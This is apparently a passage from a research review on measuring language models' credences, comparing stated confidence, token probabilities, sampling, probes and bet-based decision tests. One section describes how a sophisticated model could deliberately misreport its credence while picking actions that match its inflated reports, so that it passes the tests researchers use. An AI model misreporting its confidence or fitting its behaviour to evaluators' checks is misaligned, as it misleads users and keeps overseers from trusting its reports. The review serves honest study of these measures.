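| Plain decision | 1 | Screen the patient or not |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the disease is present, lose 1 if not |
| Error costs | 4 | A missed case costs 4 times as much as a needless screening |

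The last three examples all imply a threshold of 20% for someone who maximises expected points. The prompts also used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33%.

The latent-variable model says how z produces the answers. The stated probability s follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with z as its mean:

s ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

A larger φ makes the stated probabilities cluster more tightly around z. For each decision prompt j, the chance that the model acts (screens the patient, say, or accepts the bet) is:

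logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

Here logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)), the log-odds, and βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model acts half the time when logit(z) = −αⱼ / βⱼ, which gives its decision threshold for that prompt. The answers are independent of each other once z is fixed, so z has to account for all the correlation between them.

Suppose that for one screening prompt α is 2.2 and β is 2, which puts the threshold at 25%. A model with z = 0.40 will screen the patient 80% of the time, and one with z = 0.10 will do so 10% of the time. If a researcher thinks these two values are equally likely and then sees the model choose screening, the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of 0.40. Now take a second prompt, on which the model acts 64% of the time if z = 0.40 and 6% of the time if z = 0.10. The researcher should give a 35% probability that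 the model acts on this prompt before seeing the first answer, and 58% after seeing it. Smolin and Wilder make the same kind of calculation with all values of z and many answers at once.

Smolin and Wilder fitted α, β and φ on some cases and tested the predictions on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the numerical probability and the two five-way choices and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. The most capable models had concordance scores of 0.80 to 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, so 0.5 is chance. The predictions also explained about 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, predictions remained accurate even when the fitting data included nothing from the domain or type of decision being predicted.

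The researchers also gave the latent-variable model a second hidden number, which could affect decisions but not the average stated probability. This hardly changed its predictions. If the language model had overstated some credences and understated others while its decisions followed the true ones, the second number should have improved the predictions. The result is therefore evidence against misreporting that varies from case to case, but not against overstating every credence in the same way.

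For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder obtained from all the answers other than the one they were predicting. For weak models, it captured considerably less. They measured performance by how far concordance rose above 0.5 when they inferred z from each source. If concordance were 0.86 with the stated probability alone and 0.90 with all the other answers, for example, the stated probability would capture 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, of the performance. This result supports using stated probabilities to rank cases by credence, but it provides little evidence about the level of those probabilities, because concordance depends only on order.

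Smolin and Wilder repeated a version of the sufficiency test with z in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and outcomes was below 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. This is consistent with noise in single reports causing some of the earlier failures. However, the models and domains differed from those in the earlier tests, and Smolin and Wilder had inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing.

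Weaker models responded differently to prompts that should have been equivalent. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B used different thresholds depending on whether the prompt stated a threshold, offered a bet or set penalties for errors, and models often needed a stronger belief before accepting a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three cases. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that guide all their answers but are not in the form of probabilities. These models might then convert the same belief into numbers and decisions inconsistently.

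Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found larger failures in six small open models. They first measured each model's belief from the evidence alone, then gave it the same evidence with payoffs and asked for a probability and a decision together. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. The stated probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 points more than sampling noise could explain, although payoffs are not evidence about the event. For such models, a credence measured before a bet may not be the one they use when betting.

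### Whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

Models reason before answering, and the reasoning differs each time, so one model may reach different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder tested this by branching. For each case, they asked a model to reason about how likely the event was, without asking for a number, and collected five such pieces of reasoning. They then asked for a probability five separate times from each one, for a total of 25 answers per case. They did this for 30 cases in each domain with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

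Shared reasoning explained about half of the variance in the answers to a given case. If the belief belonged entirely to the model, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. If the answers to a case have a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 10 points when they follow the same reasoning and 14 when they follow different reasoning.

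Smolin and Wilder found a similar pattern in decisions. They collected answers to all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. They could predict decisions from probabilities, and probabilities from decisions, more accurately when both followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still helped somewhat. The conversations therefore seem to share much of what the model learned in training, and each adds something of its own.

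Philosophers disagree about what exactly would have mental states such as beliefs when a language model runs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates, including the model itself, the hardware that runs it, and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation. One objection to the model is that its behaviour varies too much between contexts for one set of beliefs to explain it. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can run on several machines and one machine serves many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, but they also take seriously two views that attribute mental states to a persona the model adopts.

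The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so nothing lasts long enough to hold a belief. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also carries forward internal results from every earlier token, and that these contain much more than the transcript. The branching test shows that "the model's credence" can be ambiguous, but it doesn't settle this dispute.

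Suppose a model's reasoning in one conversation leads it to a credence of 60%, while its average over many conversations is 45%. If it states 60%, it has honestly reported the belief it reached. A researcher who compares that statement with the average would wrongly conclude that the model overclaimed by 15 points. Answer frequencies from fresh samples have this problem because they average over many lines of reasoning. Sampling several answers after the same reasoning avoids it, but that reasoning may already have nearly determined the answer.

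If beliefs belong to personas, changing the instructions could have a similar effect. A system prompt that describes a bold expert might change which persona is speaking, and a credence measured without that prompt would then belong to a different persona.

### How overstatement can look like caution

The most serious limit of Smolin and Wilder's method as a test of honesty is that the stated probability sets the scale of z. If a model overstates all its credences, z is too high, and the overstatement appears as a change in the decision thresholds.

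Suppose training has added 0.62 to the log-odds of every probability a model states. Its credences and statements are then:

| Credence | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 94% |

The model gives equal weight to gains and losses, so it accepts an even bet when its credence is above 50%. At that point it states 65%, and the fitted threshold will be 65%. A model that stated its credences honestly but weighed losses 1.86 times as heavily as gains would have the same threshold. If δ is the amount added to the log-odds, c is the credence and s is the stated probability, then:

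α + β logit(c) = (α − βδ) + β logit(s)

The cautious, honest model and the one that overclaims would make exactly the same decisions. No number of bets on such events can distinguish them, because weighing losses more heavily shifts the threshold by the same amount in log-odds at any odds. The sufficiency and monotonicity tests cannot distinguish them either, because overstating every credence in this way preserves their order and still lets the researcher work back from each stated probability to a single credence.

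Comparing different kinds of prompt partly separates overstated credences from caution about bets. Overstatement should raise a model's thresholds for every kind of prompt, whereas caution about bets should raise them only for bets. Weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets, which overstatement alone can't explain. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this kind of behaviour, but they take no position on whether it does.

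An instruction to act at a stated probability is especially useful because it sets the threshold regardless of the model's preferences. If a model overstated its probabilities as in the table and obeyed an instruction to act at 20%, its fitted threshold would be 32%. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which suggests that its stated probabilities match whatever drives its decisions. But the prompts told the models to reason first. A model could write an inflated estimate of 30% in its reasoning and act because that exceeds 20%. The threshold would then look correct even though the estimate was inflated.

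In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reverse the inference. Using the same four medical tasks, they take the probability a model states as its belief and work out the preferences that would explain its diagnoses. They found that random errors averaging about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. Such errors mostly cancel out because they raise some probabilities and lower others, but a uniform overstatement doesn't. The overstatement in the table would lower the apparent cost of a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm from 1 to 0.54.

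Yamin and colleagues asked models to describe their preferences, but the preferences they described accounted for only 24% to 60% of their decisions, while preferences inferred from their choices accounted for 61% to 82%. Showing a model its own earlier probability estimate before it decided also changed its apparent preferences, mainly by making it less willing to defer.

The ambiguity has practical consequences. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied whether models send patients to the emergency department. An earlier evaluation had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of other patients. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this result to an implicit preference against referral, because the underlying model, GPT-5-mini, was good at ranking patients by risk.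 Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by about half, with no increase in needless referrals.

If a model overstated its probabilities uniformly, the argument from ranking would still hold, but the estimated strength of the preference would be wrong. A model that refers patients when it states at least a 50% probability of an emergency appears to treat a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral as equally bad. If its credence is 30% when it states 50%, it is treating a missed emergency as 2.3 times as bad.

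When Yamin and colleagues specified how much worse one kind of error was than another, Claude models changed their decisions in the right direction, but by less than the instructions implied. The models may have followed the instructions only partly, or they may have followed them exactly and stated less extreme probabilities than they believed. For example, if a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer anyone with at least a 1% chance of needing emergency care. If it follows that rule but states 5% when its credence is 1%, a researcher will infer that it treats a missed emergency as only 19 times as bad. Researchers need to know which explanation is right to decide whether to improve the model's instruction following or its reports of its credence.

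### Misreporting the tests would miss

According to the paper that introduced the sufficiency and monotonicity tests, passing them does not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. The paper describes a pass as closer to a failure to disprove the reported belief than to proof that the model holds it. An agent that wanted to appear certain could choose actions that fit its inflated reports if it could recognise which decisions a researcher was likely to examine.

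Ordinary training can produce the same agreement without any intent to deceive. Yamin, Fernandes and others later trained the small models in their study on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. After this training, when three of the models reasoned first, fewer than 2% of their decisions on familiar types of problem contradicted the stated probability. The training improved the models' decisions but weakened the evidence about their credence. If the original probabilities were inflated, the training would teach the model to act on the inflated figures. An interpretationist might say that those figures had become the model's beliefs, at least if it acted on them everywhere. Someone who thinks of beliefs as internal states would want to check the activations.

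A language model may also make predictable choices and still report its reasons for them inaccurately. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones. But the attribute a language model named as most important matched the one the statistical model identified only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model, so 61% isn't a direct measure of how accurately the language models report their reasons.

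All the tests of belief described here use single decisions about events with two possible outcomes, but an agent that works for hours makes many decisions that affect each other, and its beliefs change along the way. The events are also outside the model, whereas stated confidence usually concerns whether the model's own answer is right. That question also has two possible outcomes, so researchers could adapt the tests to it, but a model that has just given an answer may avoid betting against it for reasons unrelated to its credence.

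Researchers also learn little about high confidence from Smolin and Wilder's prompts. The prompts' stated thresholds, bets and penalties for errors all call for acting once credence passes a cutoff between 5% and 33%, so a model should act in every case whether its credence is 70% or 90%. To find out whether a model that says "90%" believes only 70%, researchers would need decisions with thresholds between those two figures, such as a bet that gains 25 cents if the answer is right and loses a dollar if it is wrong.

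## How often the measures disagree, and why

A credence measure would be easier to trust if other measures agreed with it. Researchers who apply several measures to the same questions usually find only weak agreement, although they have mostly tested small, open models. A model misreporting its credence is only one of several possible causes.

### The comparisons of 2024

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) used five sets of multiple-choice questions to compare the token probability of the option a model chose with the certainty it stated, for six models. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.42 for GPT-4, ranged from 0.25 to 0.40 for a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, and was close to zero for the original GPT-3. For two small open models it ranged from −0.14 to 0.15. Kumar and colleagues asked for the stated certainty in a new prompt that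 attributed the answer to "a language model" and offered six ratings. They did this to stop the model favouring its own answer, but it meant the model was rating an anonymous answer, while a test of honesty needs the certainty a model expresses to a user about its own answer.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four models answer factual questions and add "certain" or "uncertain". On individual questions, the rank correlation between this word and the token probability was 0.13 to 0.38. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by token probability and correlated the group averages, which gave 0.75 to 0.95 in six of eight comparisons. Averaging cancels out much of the noise in single answers, so even a weak tendency will put ten large groups in nearly the right order. The high group correlations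 therefore do not mean that the word is a good guide to any one answer.

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) was the widest early comparison of methods, testing five kinds of estimate on eight open models. Trained probes separated true statements from false ones best, and stated confidence came close to them in only one model. Because the probes were trained on statements labeled true or false, this ranking doesn't show which method comes closest to a model's credence.

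### Thirty models on ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight of the ten tasks, the model chose from a fixed set of answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply. The correlation between the rating and the probability the model gave its chosen option, calculated separately for each combination of model, task and prompt, averaged 0.135. At that level, one score accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other.

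The two measures agree more closely when their scores are averaged within each setting, with a correlation of 0.48 between the averages. Much of this correlation comes from pooling base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models score higher on both measures, so pooling produces a correlation even if neither group has one. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models.

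Within settings, the correlation tended to rise with model size among base models but stayed flat or fell among instruction-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the scores. The larger base models used more of the rating scale, while the larger instruction-tuned models often gave their chosen option a probability close to 1, which left little variation for the ratings to correlate with. Across 363 settings, a wider spread of ratings went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance between the two scores. When a model uses more of the scale, its ratings can therefore rank its answers more as its probabilities do, even as they differ more from those probabilities in value.

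The correlation also varied with the wording of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B on a task about combining concepts, it was 0.44 with one prompt and 0.82 with another. On a task about cause and effect, the same two prompts gave 0.14 and −0.09.

The other two tasks required free-form answers, so Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings with semantic entropy, reversed so that a high value meant agreement among the samples. For the ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions and from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage. Questions about a passage often have several good answers, so varied samples don't necessarily mean the model is in doubt.

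### An audit of five small models

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, sampled answers and probes in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used six sets of 500 questions, three on facts and three on mathematics, and published their hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

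Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. If all three reflect one stable quantity, they should at least rank the questions similarly, and the researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision.

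The decision to answer or pass used explicit scores: 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. With a penalty λ of 2, the abstention threshold λ / (1 + λ) is 2/3, so a model that maximises its expected score should answer whenever its credence is higher than that. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but they still passed on 26.8% of these high-confidence questions.

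Caution could explain some of these passes. A model with a credence of 90% would pass if it weighted a lost point more than 4.5 times as heavily as a gained one. But a cautious model should pass most often where its stated confidence is lowest, and the correlation of −0.07 shows no such tendency. The stated confidence, the decision to pass, or both had little to do with credence. The smallest of these models may also have been unable to apply the scoring rule.

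Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the probes' outputs (0.086 across all test questions) and with agreement among ten sampled answers. The probes and the sampling measure agreed moderately in most combinations of model and question set. They corroborate each other less than independent measures would, because Ghosh and colleagues trained the probes to predict whether the samples would differ. In half of the 24 combinations with a valid probe, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe did at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared.

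The correlation between stated confidence and the probes rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each score separately for each model and question set. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty. Suppose a model states 95% for every answer, but is right 80% of the time on an easy set and 20% of the time on a hard one. Calibration changes the 95% to the model's accuracy on each set, and pulls any other score, such as a probe's, towards that accuracy too. The two scores then agree closely, even though the model stated the same confidence for every question.

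### Good calibration with little information

The three signals had almost the same expected calibration error over the test questions, between 0.036 and 0.043. A reader could take this as a sign that they are interchangeable. A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows why it isn't. Sort the answers into groups by confidence, so that every answer in group k has confidence fₖ. The Brier score is then:

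Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total number of answers, oₖ is the share of right answers in the group, and ō is the share of right answers overall. The first sum, called reliability, measures calibration error, so a low value is good. The sum after the minus sign, called resolution, measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, so a high value is good. The last term, called uncertainty, depends only on ō.

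Compare a model that always states 60%, and is right 60% of the time, with one that separates its answers into two groups. The second model states 90% for half of its answers, of which 85% are right, and 30% for the other half, of which 35% are right:

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| States 90% or 30% | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

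The second model is slightly miscalibrated but much more informative, and it gets the better Brier score.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern on the 842 test questions for which they had all three signals. The models were right on 28% of them, so the uncertainty is about 0.20.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
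| Probe | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. Its resolution is half that of the sample-based scores because its scores cluster near the overall share of right answers. Much of the low calibration error comes from adjusting the scores for calibration, since the models originally stated much higher confidence.

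Resolution measures how well a signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so the table doesn't show which signal is closest to the model's credence. The decomposition does show that two measures can have nearly equal calibration errors and still disagree about which answers are doubtful. A study that reports only calibration error cannot detect that disagreement.

### Hedging or false certainty

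Ghosh and colleagues also split 831 questions at 0.5 on each signal to see in which direction the signals disagreed. They found 90 cases of "excessive hedging", where stated confidence was low but the samples agreed with each other, and only 9 of "performative certainty", where stated confidence was high but the samples differed.

Ghosh and colleagues reject the interpretation that this result shows small models understating what they know. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the calibrated stated confidence never reached 0.5, so hardly any answers could count as false certainty. All 90 cases of hedging came from two combinations, and all 9 cases of false certainty came from one. The hypothesis that features of the question decide the type of disagreement also failed, because the pattern did not repeat across combinations.

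When they replaced the quadrants with the plain difference between the two scores, the average was −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. That average doesn't measure honesty either, because calibration moves both scores towards the share of right answers. Their difference must therefore average close to zero, even if every original statement was inflated. To test whether a model overclaims, a researcher has to use the confidence it originally stated.

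### Scores bunched near the top

In the audit, 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher. Cacioli describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

Bunching lowers a correlation even if the model never gets the order wrong. Suppose a model has a different credence in each of its answers. It states 100% for the 95% of answers it is surest of and 90% for the rest. If p is the share of answers with the higher rating, the rank correlation between its statements and its credences is:

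√(3p(1 − p)) = √(3 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.38

The same formula gives the maximum rank correlation for the two-word scale that Ni and colleagues used. Llama 2 said "certain" 81% of the time, so its maximum was 0.68. The measured value was 0.24, so the coarse scale explains only part of the shortfall from 1.

Bunched statements can still be honest, because a model whose credence is above 95% on every question in an easy test should state more than 95% every time. Harder questions help to separate this case from overclaiming. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small instruction-tuned models on several benchmarks. As the questions got harder, the token probabilities of the models' answers spread out, but their stated confidence stayed high. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the models were right only 16% to 29% of the time. Their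 stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 points above the token probability of the same answers, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. It remained above both when the models gave a percentage instead of a decimal. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence and token probability usually had similar calibration errors, and neither was consistently better.

### Noise

Random error in either score also lowers the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave a formula for this attenuation in 1904:

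r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't noise, and one can estimate it by taking each measurement twice and correlating the results. The formula assumes that the two scores' errors are independent.

Take answer frequencies from ten samples. If the true frequencies in a set of questions range evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 0.083 and sampling error adds 0.017 on average, so the reliability is 0.083 / 0.100 = 0.83. If they range only from 0.8 to 1, the variance falls to 0.0033 while sampling error still adds 0.0087, and the reliability drops to 0.28. Suppose that stated confidence has a reliability of 0.60 and that the true correlation is 0.80:

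| True frequencies | Reliability of ten samples | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Spread from 0.8 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Bunching and noise therefore make each other worse. On easy questions, ten samples may be too few to show agreement that really exists.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found signs of noise in three open reasoning models. They drew up to ten replies per question, averaged the stated confidences of the replies that gave the most common answer, and compared that average with the share of replies that gave that answer. The rank correlation between the two measures rose as they used more replies. Part of this rise must come from the share's coarse scale, because with two replies the share can only be a half or 1.

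Another of their results suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. In mathematics, averaging stated confidence with agreement over two replies gave an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting right answers. With eight replies, stated confidence alone reached 0.81 and agreement alone 0.79. If both were noisy readings of a single quantity, eight readings of one should usually do better than two readings of each. The two signals seem to carry partly different information about whether the answer is right.

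Noise is an even less plausible explanation for the average correlation of 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues found. Under a fixed prompt, a token probability varies between runs only by tiny rounding differences, so the noise would have to come almost entirely from the ratings. To lower a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.135, the ratings would need a reliability of about 0.03, so a model's first rating of an answer would hardly predict its second rating of the same answer.

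Changes caused by wording need a separate check. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability (consistency across repeated runs of one prompt) from parallel-forms reliability (consistency across prompts with the same meaning). Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated runs look stable but doesn't test the effect of wording. The low correlations between the three formats in the audit could come from variation between runs or from differences in wording. The answer-or-pass format also depends on how the model weighs losses, so it isn't strictly a parallel form of the other two.

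### Different propositions and different moments

Sometimes two measures disagree because they capture different things. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that had to choose where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten. It picked "school" with a probability of 0.99 but then rated its certainty in that answer at only 0.20, which Kumar and colleagues call internal overconfidence. But "school" is clearly the best of the options, and nobody can know where an unnamed person met a friend. Both figures may therefore be right, with 0.99 as the model's confidence that "school" is the expected option and 0.20 as its confidence that the answer is true.

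In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) used five methods to ask two models how confident they were in individual words of their translations. The stated confidence had little or no correlation with the token probabilities, although the two were about equally good at finding errors, and neither was very good. When several synonyms are correct, they split the probability, so a low token probability need not mean doubt about the word.

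Mahaut and colleagues distinguish two further propositions, that a given statement is true and that the model will answer a given question correctly. A model may be unable to recall the capital of Burkina Faso but recognize "Ouagadougou" when given the name. It then has low credence that it will answer the question correctly, but high credence that the statement naming Ouagadougou as the capital is true.

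The measures can also be taken at different times. In the audit, the probes read the activations before the model had written anything, whereas people normally want to know how sure a model is of an answer it has already given. Kim and Kang found that even for one fixed answer, the token score depends heavily on the preceding prompt. A comparison that takes its two scores from different prompts may therefore find a gap that would not appear if both scores came from the same prompt.

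### When the disagreement is real

Some disagreement would probably remain after all these corrections. Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation in Gemma's activations that contains information missing from the token probabilities, so the model's stated confidence can differ from those probabilities without being misreported.

Other disagreements arise from changes in the stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues added short remarks before questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Praise such as "You are a genius" raised the average rating from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10. Criticism raised it to 8.61, and a group of remarks that included an irrelevant one about discussing philosophy with a toaster raised it to 8.65. With each kind of remark, the correlation between the ratings and token probability fell, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. The toaster remark provides no evidence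 about the answer, so if a rating rises after it, something other than evidence caused the rise. Instructing the models to report the actual probabilities from the final layer made no significant difference to the ratings or the correlation.

These causes call for different checks:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bunched scores | Add harder questions and compare levels as well as order | Statements fall as the other measure falls |
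| Noise | Repeat each measurement and correct for attenuation | The corrected correlation is close to 1 |
| Wording | Ask in several equivalent ways | Repeats of one wording agree, but different wordings do not |
| Different propositions | Apply every measure to the same full sentence, such as "St. Louis hosted the 1904 Olympics" | The gap closes |
| Different moments | Take every measure at the same point in one conversation | The gap closes |
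| Misreporting | Change the tone or the incentive, but not the evidence | Statements move while bets and other choices stay put |

Adding harder questions to check whether bunched scores are lowering the correlation can mislead, because it can also raise the correlation between two scores that respond only to difficulty. A researcher should therefore also look at the correlation among questions of similar difficulty. They should estimate noise early, because without that estimate they can't tell whether a correlation of 0.3 reflects noisy measurements or real disagreement between the measures.

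### Small models and strong ones

The low correlations seem hard to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one degree of belief predicted most of the strongest models' reports and decisions. Differences in capability are one explanation. Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of about zero in GPT-3 and 0.42 in GPT-4, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence varies less when the request for it changes. However, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.34 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.22 for the newer Qwen3, whose ratings were more bunched.

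The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder asked about events outside the model, and probabilities for such events naturally spread out. In most of the comparisons with low correlations, models rated their own answers, and those ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Smolin and Wilder also compared statements with decisions rather than token probabilities, so a strong model could do well on their test and still show a low correlation on the one Zhang and colleagues used.

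Some evidence suggests that strong models' confidence in their own answers can be uninformative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age. Only Claude Fable 5 stated significantly higher confidence when it was right, and the correlation was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong, while GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no clear relation. But the study compared stated confidence with correctness, so the models may have been honestly mistaken about how teenagers write.

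For small open models, there is strong evidence that the usual measures are not interchangeable, and a researcher who relies on one could reach a different verdict with another. The disagreement is much weaker evidence that these models misreport a credence, because bunching, wording and mismatched propositions could account for much of it. The gap of 25 to 60 points that Karmakar and Chatterjee found on hard exam questions is harder to explain this way, since both scores concern the same answers and the gap remained when the wording changed. For the strongest models, the agreement between reports and decisions makes it more likely that there is a single credence to measure, at least for events outside the model.

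## Splitting the error in stated confidence into credence error and reporting error

A model that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 points. Dividing those 30 points between credence error and reporting error takes only simple arithmetic, but the result depends on the measure of credence used.

### The squared error and its cross term

With s for the stated confidence, c for the credence and y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the error in a statement is again the reporting error plus the credence error:

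s − y = (s − c) + (c − y)

If one simply averages these differences, a statement that is 20 points too high cancels one that is 20 points too low. Squaring prevents this. With E for the average over all answers, the squared version is:

E(s − y)² = E(s − c)² + E(c − y)² + 2E[(s − c)(c − y)]

The left side is the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. The right side contains the squared reporting error, the Brier score the model would get if it stated its credence, and a cross term.

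To see when the cross term vanishes, take all the answers that share one value of s and one value of c. Within this group s − c is constant, so the group contributes that constant times the average of c − y. If the share of right answers in the group equals c, that average is zero. The cross term therefore vanishes if this holds in every group:

E(y | s, c) = c

This condition requires that the credences be calibrated and that the statement carry no information about the outcome beyond the credence, much as the sufficiency test requires of an action. When the condition holds, misreporting can only worsen the Brier score.

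The history model breaks the condition. It states 90% with a credence of 70% and is right 60% of the time. Its three terms are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, which add up to its Brier score of 0.33. The cross term depends on both errors, so the gain from correcting one depends on the size of the other. Stating its actual credence would lower the model's score by 0.08. But if its credence first fell to 60% and it still added 20 points, it would state 80% and score 0.28, and stating its actual credence would then lower the score by only 0.04.

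The cross term can also be negative. Suppose a model has a credence of 90%, is right 60% of the time and states 70%. It understates its credence by 20 points, and its credence is 30 points too high, so the cross term is 2 × (−0.20) × 0.30 = −0.12. Its Brier score is 0.04 + 0.33 − 0.12 = 0.25. An honest 90% would have scored 0.33, so the misreport made its stated confidence more accurate.

If a model's credence is 90%, stating 90% gives the best expected score calculated from that credence, 0.09, compared with 0.13 for stating 70% (lower is better). But training adjusts the model according to whether its answers were actually correct, so if 70% of them were, it rewards stating 70% whatever the model believes.

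### Three measures, three diagnoses

Suppose a researcher applies several measures to one group of answers. The model states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The answers' average token probability is 0.85, their answer frequency is 0.70, and the model's bets imply a credence of 0.60.

| Measure taken as the credence | Reporting error | Credence error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, 0.85 | 5 points | 25 points | 30 points |
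| Answer frequency, 0.70 | 20 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| Choice-implied credence, 0.60 | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |

Token probabilities attribute most of the error in the model's stated confidence to credence error, while answer frequencies attribute most of it to reporting error. The model's bets imply that its credences are right on average and that all of the error is reporting error. A developer who trusted the token probabilities would work on the model's knowledge, while one who trusted the bets would work on its reports.

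The total is 30 points on every line because the credence, c, cancels out of the identity. The two parts would add up correctly even if c were a random number, so their sum can't show whether the credence was measured correctly. The measures may also be compatible even though they give different values. For example, a model with a credence of 0.70 that weighs losses about 1.6 times as heavily as gains will bet as though its credence were 0.60.

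Karmakar and Chatterjee report measurements on MMLU-Pro that allow a rough split of this kind. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma-3-4B was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability, compared with 0.71 and 0.13 for Mistral-7B. If all these errors are overconfidence and token probability is the model's credence, Gemma's stated confidence has about 50 points of credence error and 29 of reporting error, while Mistral's has 13 and 58. The split is rough because ECE ignores the direction of an error.

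It also depends on the formula for token probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the ECE with and without dividing the token probability by the total probability of the valid answer letters. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, this choice changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.89 to 0.07. Part of the effect arose because their software identified the model's answer by one rule when scoring confidence and another when scoring correctness. With the same rule for both, the average change was still 0.114.

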